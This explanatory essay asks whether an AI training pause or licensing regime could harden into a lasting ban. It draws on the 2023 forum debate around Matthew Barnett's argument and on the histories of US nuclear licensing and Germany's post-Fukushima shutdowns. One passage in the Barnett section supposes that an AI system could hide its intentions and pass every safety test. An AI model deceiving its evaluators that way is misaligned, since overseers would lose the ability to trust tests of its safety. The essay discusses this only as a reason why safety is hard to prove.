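# Could an AI pause or licensing regime become a permanent freeze?

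## The worry that a temporary halt would never be lifted

An AI pause, or moratorium, is a halt to some defined activity in the development of artificial intelligence, usually the training of very large models, that is intended to be temporary. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when about 30,000 people, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training for six months. (The count comes from *Debate series*, the announcement of an online debate on the subject that opened that September.) Some opponents of a pause, and some people who share the signatories' fear of AI, worry that once governments had stopped the work, they would never let it start again.

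The debate took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users are concerned with risks to human survival. The participants disagreed about most things but largely agreed on what a pause would stop, and the blogger Scott Alexander described this shared picture a month later in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. Governments would ban new frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. They would set the limit by training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A typical suggestion in 2023 was to forbid anything above the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year. Smaller models and new uses of existing ones would either stay unrestricted or go through an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. States would enforce the ban by monitoring high-performance chips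 at home and refusing to export them to countries that didn't join.

David Manheim (2023) wrote in *What's in a Pause?*, the essay meant to frame the debate, that under a pause nobody would withdraw existing systems, academics could keep studying them, and safety research could continue as long as it did not involve building something dangerous.

Under a pause, nobody may do what it forbids until it is lifted, while a licensing regime lets any developer train or release a model once an official body has given permission. In practice, people combine the two. Manheim, for example, wanted standards that would sort future models into those that are banned outright, those that need approval, and those that developers can deploy without it.

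If a government forbids training above some compute limit for six months, that is a pause with an end date. A legislature can write the date into the statute as a sunset clause, under which the law expires unless legislators renew it. A halt can instead last until a stated finding or event, called a release condition, such as a regulator judging that developers can control their systems. If nobody can predict when the release condition will be met, the halt is an indefinite pause, though it might still end within two years. A permanent freeze is a halt that in practice never ends, whatever the statute says. A de facto ban requires no formal halt. The activity stays legal, but the rules make it so slow or expensive that it is impractical.

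Alexander noted that the organisers of the 2023 debate could not find anyone to defend the plain six-month pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter. The versions people defended had less definite end points. One was to stop just before dangerous AI arrives, for as long as the leading country's advantage over its rivals allows. Another was to stop until governments had built a working regulator, and a few people wanted a total stop. *Deconfusing pauses*, a later post on the same forum, also distinguishes a moratorium, which aims to prevent very advanced AI for a long time, from slowing, which gains time through ordinary regulation and economic measures and does not need every country to agree.

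### The accelerationist complaint

Accelerationists hold that people should develop AI faster, or at least that governments should not slow it by regulation. Their best-known text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen, who co-wrote the first widely used web browser and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen listed among his enemies the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should restrict an activity that might do serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. He claimed that its inventors wanted to prevent the large-scale use of civilian nuclear power, and he called the result "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He wrote that the same bad ideas that had "effectively outlawed fission" would be turned against nuclear fusion next. He also argued that AI could prevent deaths from disease,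 car crashes and many other causes, so any slowdown would let people die whom AI could have saved, and he called such deaths "a form of murder".

Andreessen linked computing to atomic power in an interview with the writer James Pethokoukis, *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*. He said microchips and software had escaped criticism for forty or fifty years because people feel threatened by a dam or a large aircraft but seldom by something too small to see. Now critics were directing at computing the "fearmongering" they had once directed at atomic power. Drawing on the nineteenth-century economist Frédéric Bastiat, he argued that such errors persist because people see the risks of a technology but not what they lose by going without it. It would follow, though Andreessen does not spell this out, that a regulator who has stopped a technology faces little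 pressure to allow it again, because the people it would have helped, such as patients whom a missing medicine would have saved, do not know who they are.

Andreessen's argument has a large gap when applied to pauses, because he never asks whether a halt with an end date would end on that date. He objects to all slowing, short or long, and offers nuclear power as proof of how badly it can go. His evidence for this is thin. The manifesto has a list of people to read instead of endnotes, and Andreessen writes there that President Nixon wanted 1,000 reactors by 2000, but in the interview he gives the date as 1980. The economist John Quiggin (2023) thought nuclear power was the wrong example. He pointed out that solar power had gone from almost nothing to about 400 gigawatts of new capacity a year, nearly as much as all the nuclear capacity in the world, while new reactors barely kept pace with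 the closure of old ones. The comparison doesn't explain why reactor building stalled, but it is a reason not to assume that every technology that stagnates does so because a regulator stopped it.

The manifesto still mattered politically. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, listened to Andreessen and that Andreessen was due at Schumer's next expert forum on AI within days. Andreessen's firm has not dropped the manifesto, and on 1 January 2026 it reposted a 2023 conversation about it, Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

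### Matthew Barnett's argument

"The Possibility of an Indefinite AI Pause", which Matthew Barnett wrote for the September 2023 debate, explains how a temporary halt might turn into a lasting one. The manifesto, which appeared a month later, gives no such explanation. Barnett accepted that AI carried serious risks and that nobody had yet worked out how to deploy the most advanced systems safely.

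Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause on advanced AI at between 10% and 50%. By an indefinite pause he meant legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed, predictable expiry. He defined advanced AI as AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work at a running cost below $25 per hour of equivalent thinking.

Barnett's 10–50% range is wide. It is a judgement, supported by the reasons in his essay, and he did not derive it from a model or a count of past cases. His definition requires a delay of ten years "beyond" what would otherwise have happened, which nobody can observe, so even in hindsight people could dispute whether a given set of rules had met the test. A halt that delayed AI by fifteen years and then ended would count in full, so the range is not an estimate of the chance of a permanent freeze. He discussed that possibility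 separately, saying that it might happen if a very stable world regime kept a ban going for centuries, but that he did not find it particularly plausible.

He saw three ways an indefinite pause might come about. Governments could write one into law directly, out of the kind of broad fear that led to bans on human cloning. They could impose a halt meant to be short and then extend it, as he thought Germany had done when its three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 became part of a complete phase-out. Or they could regulate so strictly that the rules amounted to a ban. His example was American nuclear power, where, he argued, officials could keep tightening requirements with no obvious limit. A regulatory ratchet is a process like this, in which authorities add requirements over time and rarely remove them.

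A commenter on Barnett's essay objected that its nuclear example relied on a single author with a stake in the nuclear industry, and the commenter offered peer-reviewed work instead. Barnett replied that he had linked to a critical review of that author's book and that the new evidence did not contradict him, but he conceded that he did not know much about the question.

Barnett's most important reason for thinking that a temporary halt would be extended by default is that developers may be unable to prove their systems safe. Many of the people who most want a pause fear that an AI system could hide its intentions even under close examination. If they are right, passing every test does not show that a system is safe, because a deceptive system would pass as well. Without a great advance in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, a developer could not give the regulator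 any evidence that would count. Barnett concluded that if the law required companies to prove their systems safe before release, they would not manage it in six months, and he doubted that they could in decades, "or perhaps even centuries".

The strength of this argument depends on what "prove" means. Barnett said he meant it strictly, and a regulator that accepted weaker evidence, such as a good record in limited use, could approve a system much sooner. But when a commenter said they expected a halt to end once researchers had done enough safety work, Barnett replied that people would disagree about what was enough, because they differ in how much risk they will tolerate and disagree deeply about how risky the technology is. He guessed that at any given moment a sizeable share of people would say the research was not finished, so if society ever did go ahead, it would do so against the wishes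 of many.

A second reason is that the people who start a halt do not control it. The researchers calling for a pause in 2023 wanted time to make AI safe, and most would presumably want the technology afterwards. Others would support the same halt because they feared for their jobs, had moral objections to AI, or disliked change. For them the halt has no natural end, since better safety research would not prevent job losses. Barnett thought such groups might take over the policy. Alexander quotes a similar prediction from Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the same debate. She expected whether and how to lift a pause to become a culture-war issue "almost totally divorced from the actual state of safety research".

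The last of Barnett's main reasons rests on compute overhang. During a pause on training, chip makers keep producing faster and cheaper hardware, and researchers keep finding more efficient methods. When the halt ends, developers can use all of it at once, and capability may jump suddenly instead of rising in steps. Belrose calculated the effect of hardware alone. If the performance that a dollar buys keeps doubling every two and a half years, it will be 16 times greater after a ten-year pause and 256 times greater after twenty. Most critics of a pause use the overhang to argue that a halt would make AI more dangerous, but Barnett used it to argue that a halt would last. Governments could see the jump coming, and it would grow the longer they waited, so a government that was nervous about lifting the halt after two years would have more reason to be nervous after ten.

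He added, anecdotally, that hardly anyone who worried about AI risk was calling for immediate strict regulation before 2022, but that such calls were common by late 2023. He expected more of them as the systems improved.

Barnett granted that a long halt would buy time for safety research and policy work, but he thought these gains would shrink with each further year while the drawbacks grew. A halt would deprive people now alive of the wealth and medical progress that AI might bring. If it lasted more than a few decades, it would also require worldwide enforcement that he feared would amount to a police state. He was much less sure about short pauses and declined to take a strong position on them. He did not oppose regulation as such, and had some sympathy for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and for licences to deploy powerful systems, though he said he could not judge either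 without the details.

That last reservation is serious. A licence to deploy leaves a company free to train its model, and a regulator with modest demands might approve most applicants. But if the regulator instead required strict proof of safety, the company would face the standard that Barnett thought nobody could meet, and the licensing regime he offered as an alternative to a pause would become the de facto ban he described.

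### What his critics answered and what they accepted

Manheim replied in the comments, objecting first that nobody in the debate, with one partial exception, was asking for the kind of fixed pause that the open letter described. He made a similar complaint about the overhang in a comment under Belrose's essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*. He agreed that stopping for a while and then removing all limits would make a sudden jump more likely, but said that no one was proposing to do that. This is a fair answer to Barnett's third reason, at least in principle, because if regulators lift the limits in stages, there need be no single frightening day. But it assumes that they could keep to a schedule under the political pressures that Belrose described.

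Manheim wanted lasting restrictions. His essay proposed an indefinite moratorium on each type of dangerous model, with AI safety experts on a governing body relaxing the rules for particular kinds of system as they came to agree that those kinds were safe enough. He also wanted governments to build the means of stopping before they needed it. He called on every country to immediately pass a law that would, from 2025, ban the training or deployment of any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body had reviewed and approved it. He thought it foolhardy not to build a stop button just because it might not be needed, since he did not think anyone could build one later.

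Manheim's position on duration is close to Barnett's. He wrote in the comments that he wanted continued restrictions, "forever", on any system that was not "pretty rigorously provably safe". If such rules held AI back by more than ten years, they would meet Barnett's definition. The two disagree about whether that would be bad and how hard the release condition would be to meet. Manheim uses two standards for that condition without choosing between them. A developer might be able to show that a narrow class of systems is "safe enough" for experts to agree on, but the "rigorously provably safe" standard is open to Barnett's argument about proof. Barnett said he would be happy to lock in rules that stopped dangerous AI if anyone knew how to write them, but that a moratorium in the ordinary sense means not building the technology until the moratorium ends.

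Manheim moved further toward Barnett's view after the debate. In a follow-up that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, he said Barnett had mostly convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. He still did not believe that a policy would stay in place indefinitely once people agreed that it was irrelevant. Barnett's earlier writing implies that he did not expect people to agree on that.

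Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, thought a global totalitarian government was extremely unlikely. He thought pausing AI would raise the risk only slightly, because people and states would almost certainly abandon the pause before accepting such enforcement. He added that most of the benefit of advocating a pause lay in outcomes other than an indefinite pause. Barnett replied that totalitarian states had been fairly common in the last century, and that about 26% of the world's population already lived in closed autocracies.

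Stein-Perlman's reply is a good one against a permanent freeze, because if keeping the halt going eventually requires measures that no free country would tolerate, the halt breaks down and the technology arrives late instead of never. The reply is much weaker against the ten-year delay that Barnett defined, since a single country can hold back an industry with paperwork for a decade without secret police. Alexander suggested that people a century ago would have been surprised to learn that California had more or less banned building houses, and would have assumed that this took a police state. Barnett replied that American courts had approved zoning in 1926, that its opponents had feared this very result, and that housing was easier to restrict anyway, since a ban on AI fails if one country allows it. When asked, in effect, whether mere annoyance could hold AI back for decades, Alexander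 answered no based on his reasoning about the particulars, but "maybe" based on the general record.

Some advocates accept a long halt. Holly Elmore, who was organising protests against AI companies at the time, wrote to Alexander that people like her mostly wanted a pause long enough for safety research to succeed or for good regulation to take hold. If safe AI turned out to be impossible, she wrote, people would at least stay alive during the pause. Barnett's prediction is an objection for people who support a pause on the understanding that it will be brief, but not for those who share Elmore's aim.

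### Six questions to ask of a halt

Barnett sorted past moratoria into those that authorities soon lifted and those that became indefinite bans. He did not explain in detail why each case turned out as it did, but the disagreements above suggest possible explanations.

1. How did it begin? Scientists who agree among themselves to stop can agree to resume, while a ban in statute needs a legislature to act again.

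2. What could end it? There may be an expiry date, a release condition or a scheduled review, or the law may be silent.

3. Who had to prove what? Sometimes developers must show that their work is safe, and sometimes officials must show that it is dangerous. The strength of the proof matters as much as who has to provide it.

4. Who gained from keeping it? This covers Barnett's fear that people with other motives would take over the ban, and it includes competitors and officials as well as campaigners.

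5. Where could the work continue? Research that moves abroad, or into a permitted neighbouring technique, may put pressure on a government to reopen. It may also make the halt easier to live with, so that nobody bothers to lift it.

6. What happened? The date on which a halt ended in law is only part of the answer, because investors and specialists may have left in the meantime, and the work may not have come back.

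## Civilian nuclear power in the United States

Critics of an AI pause cite American nuclear power more often than any other example. No federal law ever banned new reactors, but utilities placed their last orders of the twentieth century in 1978, and nobody in the country began building a reactor for about thirty years after 1979. If regulation was the reason, it amounted to a ban, and Barnett's fear that rules could tighten until nobody can comply has a precedent. The example is much weaker if utilities had lost interest in reactors for other reasons.

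### Licences and the radiation rule

Nearly every reactor now running in the United States went through a two-step licensing process. The utility first applied for a construction permit to the Atomic Energy Commission or, from 1975, its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It submitted a preliminary safety analysis, which described the site, the design and the accidents the plant had to withstand. The commission's staff questioned the utility and wrote their own evaluation. An expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gave its opinion, and a licensing board held a public hearing where opponents could contest the application. After a 1971 court decision about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, the commission also had to assess each plant's environmental effects in full.

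The construction permit allowed the utility to build the plant. To run it, the utility also needed an operating licence, so it submitted a final safety analysis and might face another hearing. In 1989 the NRC added a combined licence to build and operate a plant. A company applying for one can use a design that the NRC has already certified.

At both steps the utility had to show that its plant would be safe, and the commission could order changes to a plant already under construction. A utility could therefore spend years on a plant without knowing exactly what it would have to build.

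Under separate radiation rules, an operator may expose a worker to at most 50 millisieverts a year and a member of the public to at most 1 millisievert, about a third of what an average American receives from natural sources. The operator must also keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which means making every reasonable effort to stay as far below the limits as is practical, considering the available technology and the costs and benefits of improving on it. The ALARA rule is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that even a very small dose raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size, so every reduction has some benefit.

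Unlike a fixed dose limit, ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") can keep getting stricter. If one plant halves its workers' exposure at modest cost, it shows that the lower dose is achievable, and inspectors can ask why other plants have not reached it. The next improvement starts from that lower dose, and nothing in the rule would loosen the standard again. Some critics add that utilities would gain nothing in the long run from cheaper reactors, because any savings would make further protection look affordable and therefore reasonable.

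The word "reasonably" in "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) is supposed to keep radiation requirements from tightening indefinitely. In 1975 the NRC set a dollar threshold for reducing routine releases of radiation. A plant had to add equipment only if the equipment cost less than $1,000 for each person-rem it avoided. A person-rem is a hundredth of a sievert, added up over the surrounding population. Applied as written, the threshold limits how far the requirements can tighten. The main studies of reactor costs do not measure how much ALARA contributed to those costs, and there is far better evidence of a ratchet in the engineering rules meant to prevent accidents.

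The number of official guides on how to design and build a reactor grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to the energy analyst Charles Komanoff, quoted in *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (Institute for Progress, 2023). Many of the additions followed real discoveries. Designers had not considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant at Bodega Bay in California, near the San Andreas fault, and there were no tornado requirements until a company applied to build where tornadoes were common. When the NRC learned of a new way for a reactor to fail, it changed the rules, often for plants under construction as well as for future ones.

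### Orders, build times and costs

By the end of 1982, American utilities had cancelled 100 reactors, which made up 45% of all the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered, after spending about $10 billion on them (US Energy Information Administration, *Nuclear Plant Cancellations*, 1983). More than half of all the reactors ordered were eventually cancelled, including every one ordered after 1973 (Koomey and Hultman, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, 2011).

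Construction also slowed. Plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months, but by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely needed 150 to 200, as Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* Over the same period, the "overnight" cost, which excludes interest, rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity to nearly $11,000 for plants finished after 1979. Construction times and costs varied widely, however. St. Lucie-2 in Florida, one of the last reactors of that era, took six years and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars.

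Reactors ordered before the slump kept opening through the 1980s, so the country had about 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 1990. It still had about 97 gigawatts in 2024, because a few late completions and upgrades of old reactors had roughly balanced the closures. Nuclear plants still supplied about a fifth of American electricity that year.

### Whether regulation stopped the orders

The case against the regulators rests largely on how changing rules affected half-built plants. The Institute for Progress describes what happened at Diablo Canyon in California when two components were in each other's way. On an ordinary site, the crew would have moved one. At Diablo Canyon, someone had to document the conflict, an engineer had to evaluate it and prepare a drawing, and the crew had to work elsewhere for days or weeks until the approval came. This happened thousands of times. A 1980 study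 that the institute cites attributed a 176% increase in plant costs between the late 1960s and mid-1970s to new regulation.

On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC then imposed a formal moratorium on operating licences, which ended after ten months, but the new safety requirements stayed in place. Pielke reports in the second part of his essay that reactors under construction at the time of the accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants. Ted Nordhaus concluded in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that these delays and costs were why the United States stopped building reactors.

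The dates don't fit that conclusion. The last order came the year before the accident, and Koomey and Hultman found that about 40% of all the cancellations came before 1979, a figure they repeated in their journal article *Three Mile Island* (2013). In the second half of 1974, utilities postponed about half of all nuclear projects, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Construction costs also rose by 190% among the 48 reactors that utilities began after 1967 and finished before the accident, as the Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* notes.

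None of this clears the regulators of blame, because the rules had been multiplying since 1971. The case for clearing them is that utilities had several other reasons to stop.

Electricity use grew by about 7% a year from 1960 until the early 1970s, and utilities ordered reactors expecting that growth to continue. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth slowed to about 3% a year. Utilities usually want 15–20% more capacity than peak demand. By 1975 they had 35% more, and the margin stayed between 30% and 41% until 1984. Utilities with that much spare capacity did not need more reactors, even if licences were easy to get.

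Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980. *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors* (Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues) reports that interest makes up on average 46% of the upfront cost of an American reactor, so high rates hurt nuclear projects unusually badly. Utilities had also managed many of these projects badly. Koomey and Hultman write that companies moved to bigger reactors before they had learned from the smaller ones, and that some began construction with only 10% of the design finished. In 1978 Congress opened electricity generation to independent companies. After that, investors began to bear the risk of cost overruns, which utilities had been able to pass on to their customers.

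The Energy Information Administration collected the reasons utilities gave for the 100 cancellations. They cited lower demand forecasts in about half of the cases, difficulty raising money in 44, regulation in 37, and cheaper alternatives in 18. They never cited regulation as the only cause, although a utility explaining a large loss to its shareholders would have had a strong incentive to blame the government. A 1980 federal review, *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays*, also lists the fall in demand growth first.

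Weak demand and expensive credit would probably have ended the ordering boom without any new rules, but they don't explain why reactors fared so much worse than other power plants. Over the same ten years, utilities with the same customers and banks cancelled only 39 coal, oil and gas units, with about a fifth of the capacity of the cancelled reactors. The Energy Information Administration attributed the difference to longer building times, higher capital costs and greater uncertainty about the final cost, all of which regulation had made worse. It judged that regulation could not justify a cancellation by itself but could create the conditions for one. That seems right, because a rule change that delayed a plant by two years did far more harm when the utility was borrowing at 20% to build a plant whose electricity it no longer needed.

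### What made reactors so expensive

American regulators are less to blame for rising reactor costs if costs rose in every country than if they rose only in the United States. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Nordhaus compared countries using the largest collection of cost data so far, which covered the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary by the Breakthrough Institute, the research group where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, reports that costs rose much faster in the United States than elsewhere. Costs fell continuously in South Korea, where a single utility designs, builds and runs every plant. The three researchers concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

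Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) rejected this in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*. They argued that overnight costs leave out the interest that builds up during construction, and so hide much of the cost of delay. They added that the French figures were about €10 billion too low even as overnight costs, and that the Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility without an independent audit. They said the original paper's graphs show costs rising from the 1970s onward almost everywhere except Korea. They also complained that nobody could check the data, which can now be downloaded from the Breakthrough Institute's page. Gilbert and colleagues noticed that the number of Korean reactors varied between 24 and 28 in different parts of the original paper.

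The criticisms seriously weaken the claim that costs have no tendency to rise, because nobody can verify the best counterexample. Gilbert and colleagues also had data on 180 reactors in seven countries, more than 97% of which had gone over budget. The average overrun was 117%, compared with 13% for coal, gas and similar plants and 1% for solar. Builders working under quite different regulators had all found reactors hard to build. However, the two sides disagree less about the United States than they seem to. Koomey and colleagues agreed that new rules after Three Mile Island had raised American costs, and Lovering's figures still show that costs rose much more in the United States than in other countries.

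In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) calculated a learning rate from data on 107 American plants. A learning rate is the percentage by which the cost of a technology falls each time the total amount built doubles. Forecasters usually assume a rate of 1–10% for reactors, but the American rate was −115%, meaning that each doubling multiplied the cost by 2.15. Costs also rose within each of the four most common designs, so the mix of designs does not explain the result.

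To find the source of the cost increase, they divided the cost of one standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts, such as the turbine or the site supervisors' salaries, and compared each account in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, which include engineering, supervision and temporary buildings but not concrete or machinery, caused 72% of the increase. The government database behind the figures lists safety rules as the first explanation, followed by designers' reactions to the rules, rework, inflexible quality checks, and low morale resulting from all of these. It gives no share of the increase for any of them.

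The researchers could estimate such shares only for the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attributed about 30% of its cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interrupting the work, about another 30% to design changes, and the remaining 40% or so to productivity losses that no rule had directly caused, such as workers waiting for tools.

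This result covers one building, which accounts for 3–4% of a plant's cost. Most of the increase in the building's cost came after 1987, when Westinghouse adopted a new design with a much thicker steel shell. The Institute for Progress is therefore wrong to cite the result as showing that regulation caused at least 30% of the increase in the cost of plants between 1976 and 1988. Regulation's share could be larger for a whole plant, since engineers also changed designs for safety reasons, but nobody has measured it.

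The same study helps explain why the industry struggled to restart. Since the 1990s, companies have begun two large projects, each with two reactors. The owners of the VC Summer project in South Carolina abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The Vogtle project in Georgia finished its reactors in 2023 and 2024, years late and at more than twice the original estimate. Workers at the two sites poured concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. Experienced builders had retired or moved on during the gap, and few manufacturers still sought to qualify for nuclear work. A halt that lasts for decades can therefore continue after its original causes have ended, because the industry has lost the people who knew how to do the work.

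### California's condition

Some states did forbid new reactors. In 1976 California passed a law that bars its officials from approving a site for a new nuclear plant until there are solutions for reprocessing used fuel and disposing of the waste. For disposal, the state's energy commission must find that the federal government has approved a demonstrated method for high-level waste. The law has no end date. Two utilities challenged it, but the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in 1983, accepting that California wanted to protect its electricity customers from financial risk and was not regulating radiation safety, which is a federal matter.

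At the time, California's condition seemed likely to be met. A 1982 federal law committed the government to start collecting waste by 1998, and in 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study. Nevada fought the plan, and the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010. No permanent repository has opened, so the condition is still unmet after fifty years.

A utility that wants to build a reactor in California can do nothing to meet the waste condition, and neither can the officials who would have to certify that it has been met. Meeting it depends on Congress, a federal department and another state, none of which loses anything when California has no new reactors. Opponents of nuclear power have no reason to want the waste problem solved. The Energy Information Administration's study listed both coal businesses and environmentalists as possible sources of political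 opposition to reactors.

Five other states have lifted similar moratoriums. Wisconsin repealed its law in 2016, Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022. Illinois allowed small reactors again under a 2023 law and large ones under a law its governor signed in January 2026. There was still no repository for nuclear waste in any of these years, but legislators decided that the requirement for one no longer mattered. These cases show that a halt without an end date can end, but that its timing may have nothing to do with whether its release condition is met. No utility has yet completed a new reactor in any of the five states.

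### The rules loosen

The federal rules have also begun to loosen. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a licensing process suited to new kinds of reactor. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut some licensing fees, offered prizes for new technology, and ordered the commission to restate its mission so that it would not limit nuclear power unnecessarily. In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear energy. According to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, one of them, Executive Order 14300, gave the NRC nine months to propose a complete revision of its rules and eighteen to finish it. The order also set an eighteen-month limit for deciding on a new reactor and told the commission to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model.

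The NRC finished several of the new rules in 2026. In March it completed the new licensing process that Congress had requested seven years earlier. Companies can now show that an unusual design is safe without following requirements written for conventional reactors. The NRC had approved only two plants under the previous framework since 1989, according to a count by the American Action Forum, a think tank, cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026). In May the commission began to let applicants rely on general findings for 100 of the 119 environmental questions about a new reactor, according to the National Law Review's *NRC's Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026).

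On 30 October, the NRC announced a rule that limits contested hearings to 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on the complexity of the case. These hearings often used to take years. The rule applies to proceedings announced from 3 December. Hearings will also start while staff are still reviewing the application (The Vanguard USA, *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings*, 2026).

These changes speed up licensing, but the applicant must still prove that the reactor is safe. The NRC says its safety standards have not changed. Critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists doubt that the reviews will stay independent, and the commission has been losing staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the most senior staff had left and that interns and fellows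 would replace them. An accident under the new rules could quickly reverse political support for faster licensing.

The loosening has not yet produced much electricity. Nobody has completed another large reactor since Vogtle. Kairos Power in Tennessee and TerraPower in Wyoming broke ground on smaller reactors of new types in 2024, but neither supplies power yet. In August 2026 the US Army awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build very small reactors at military bases, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. The American halt easily passes Barnett's ten-year test, though it was not a permanent freeze. The government took about 45 years to make a serious effort to undo it.

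### Muddling along

Barnett and others in the 2023 debate feared that a long halt to AI would need a police state or lead to stagnation. A reply from that October, *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, uses nuclear power against them. Its author imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission had still expected nuclear power to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, so the listener might well have assumed that a war, an economic collapse or a dictatorship had intervened. In fact regulation made reactors uneconomical, and growth and innovation continued in other industries. (In a footnote, the author admits to having stretched the dates, since one reactor begun in 1973 opened in 2016.)

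The author gives a similar answer to the worry about enforcement, arguing that innovation in most industries depends on a few cities with the right mix of skills, capital and law. When regulation ruins one of these clusters, the work seldom moves elsewhere intact. The author argues that American rules therefore slowed reactor research everywhere, and that countries still building reactors use designs from before 1970. The author presents this as evidence about halts of roughly fifty years, but concedes that there is much less historical evidence about halts of a thousand years.

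This is a good answer to the idea that only a police state can hold back a technology. As evidence about AI, it has the same weakness as the accelerationists' use of nuclear power, because both assume that regulation was the main thing holding nuclear power back. If utilities had too much capacity and could not afford to borrow, regulators were holding back something that few customers badly wanted. They might find it much harder to hold back a product that was already making money. One commenter also objected that a fifty-year ban would outlast most of the people the commenter loved, a loss that a comparison of growth rates does not measure.

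Some of the nuclear experience would carry over to AI. A licensing body for frontier models would probably put the burden of proof on the developer and add a requirement for each new danger it learned of. If a halt lasted long enough, researchers would move into other fields.

The economics of AI and nuclear power are less alike. Leading models and reactors are both expensive to build, but another commenter on the essay pointed out that a reactor takes six to eight years to build and longer to pay for itself, while a company can train and release a model within a year and perhaps recover its money a few years later. AI developers would therefore have less interest to pay during a delay, and politicians would see sooner what they were giving up. The essay's author replied in 2023 that policymakers did not expect enormous gains from AI, and noted that a British strategy document mentioned AI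 15 times and nuclear matters 43 times. Those counts were weak evidence of policymakers' expectations even then, and may be outdated now.

Nuclear power also had substitutes. When a utility cancelled a reactor, its customers got the same electricity from coal or gas and hardly noticed. Cheap gas later became one of the main reasons for closing old reactors. For much of what developers hope AI will do, the substitute is human labour, which is more expensive and in some cases cannot do the job at all. That would put more pressure on a government to lift a halt on AI, although workers who feared for their jobs would press to keep it.

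AI also changes much faster than reactor technology. A reactor design from the 1960s is still worth building, so a company can use a licence that takes three years to get, but an AI model may be obsolete after the same delay. A licensing process as slow as the old nuclear one could amount to a ban on frontier AI even if the regulator eventually approved every application.

Military use may be the most important difference between nuclear power and AI. The American nuclear industry grew out of submarine reactors, and the US Navy kept building those throughout the civilian halt. The halt therefore didn't weaken the armed forces, and they had little reason to oppose it. Many AI models serve both civilian and military users, so a halt that covered both would meet resistance that the nuclear rules never did. A halt that exempted the military would preserve expertise and leave a way to resume civilian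 development. American nuclear regulation now has such a route. Under a rule of October 2026, a company that has tested a reactor in a military or Energy Department programme can use the results to apply for a civilian licence.

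## Nuclear shutdowns in Germany and Japan after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's north-east coast, and three of its reactors melted down. The German government then suspended its oldest reactors for three months, but they never ran again. Japan also shut down its reactors, with no date set for restarting them, and 15 had restarted by late 2026.

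### Germany's moratorium and phase-out

Germany had decided to give up nuclear power ten years before the accident. In June 2001 a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities on how much more electricity each plant could produce. These amounts corresponded to an operating life of about 32 years per plant, according to *Operating times and electricity volumes of German nuclear power plants* from BASE, the federal office for the safety of nuclear waste. Parliament wrote the agreement into the Atomic Energy Act in April 2002 and banned the construction of new plants.

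A coalition of conservatives and liberals under Angela Merkel loosened the law in December 2010. It let the seven oldest reactors run 8 years longer and the other ten 14 years longer, but kept the ban on new plants. The Fukushima accident happened three months later. On 14 March 2011, Merkel's government announced the "nuclear moratorium", which required the seven oldest reactors to stop for three months while experts re-examined the safety of every German plant. An eighth reactor, Krümmel, was already off the grid.

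Merkel's government also convened an ethics commission, which concluded that Germany could give up nuclear power within a decade. On 30 June the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted by a large majority to phase it out. The new law, which took effect on 6 August, ended the eight idle reactors' right to operate, cancelled the 2010 extension and set a closing date for each of the other nine, the last by the end of 2022.

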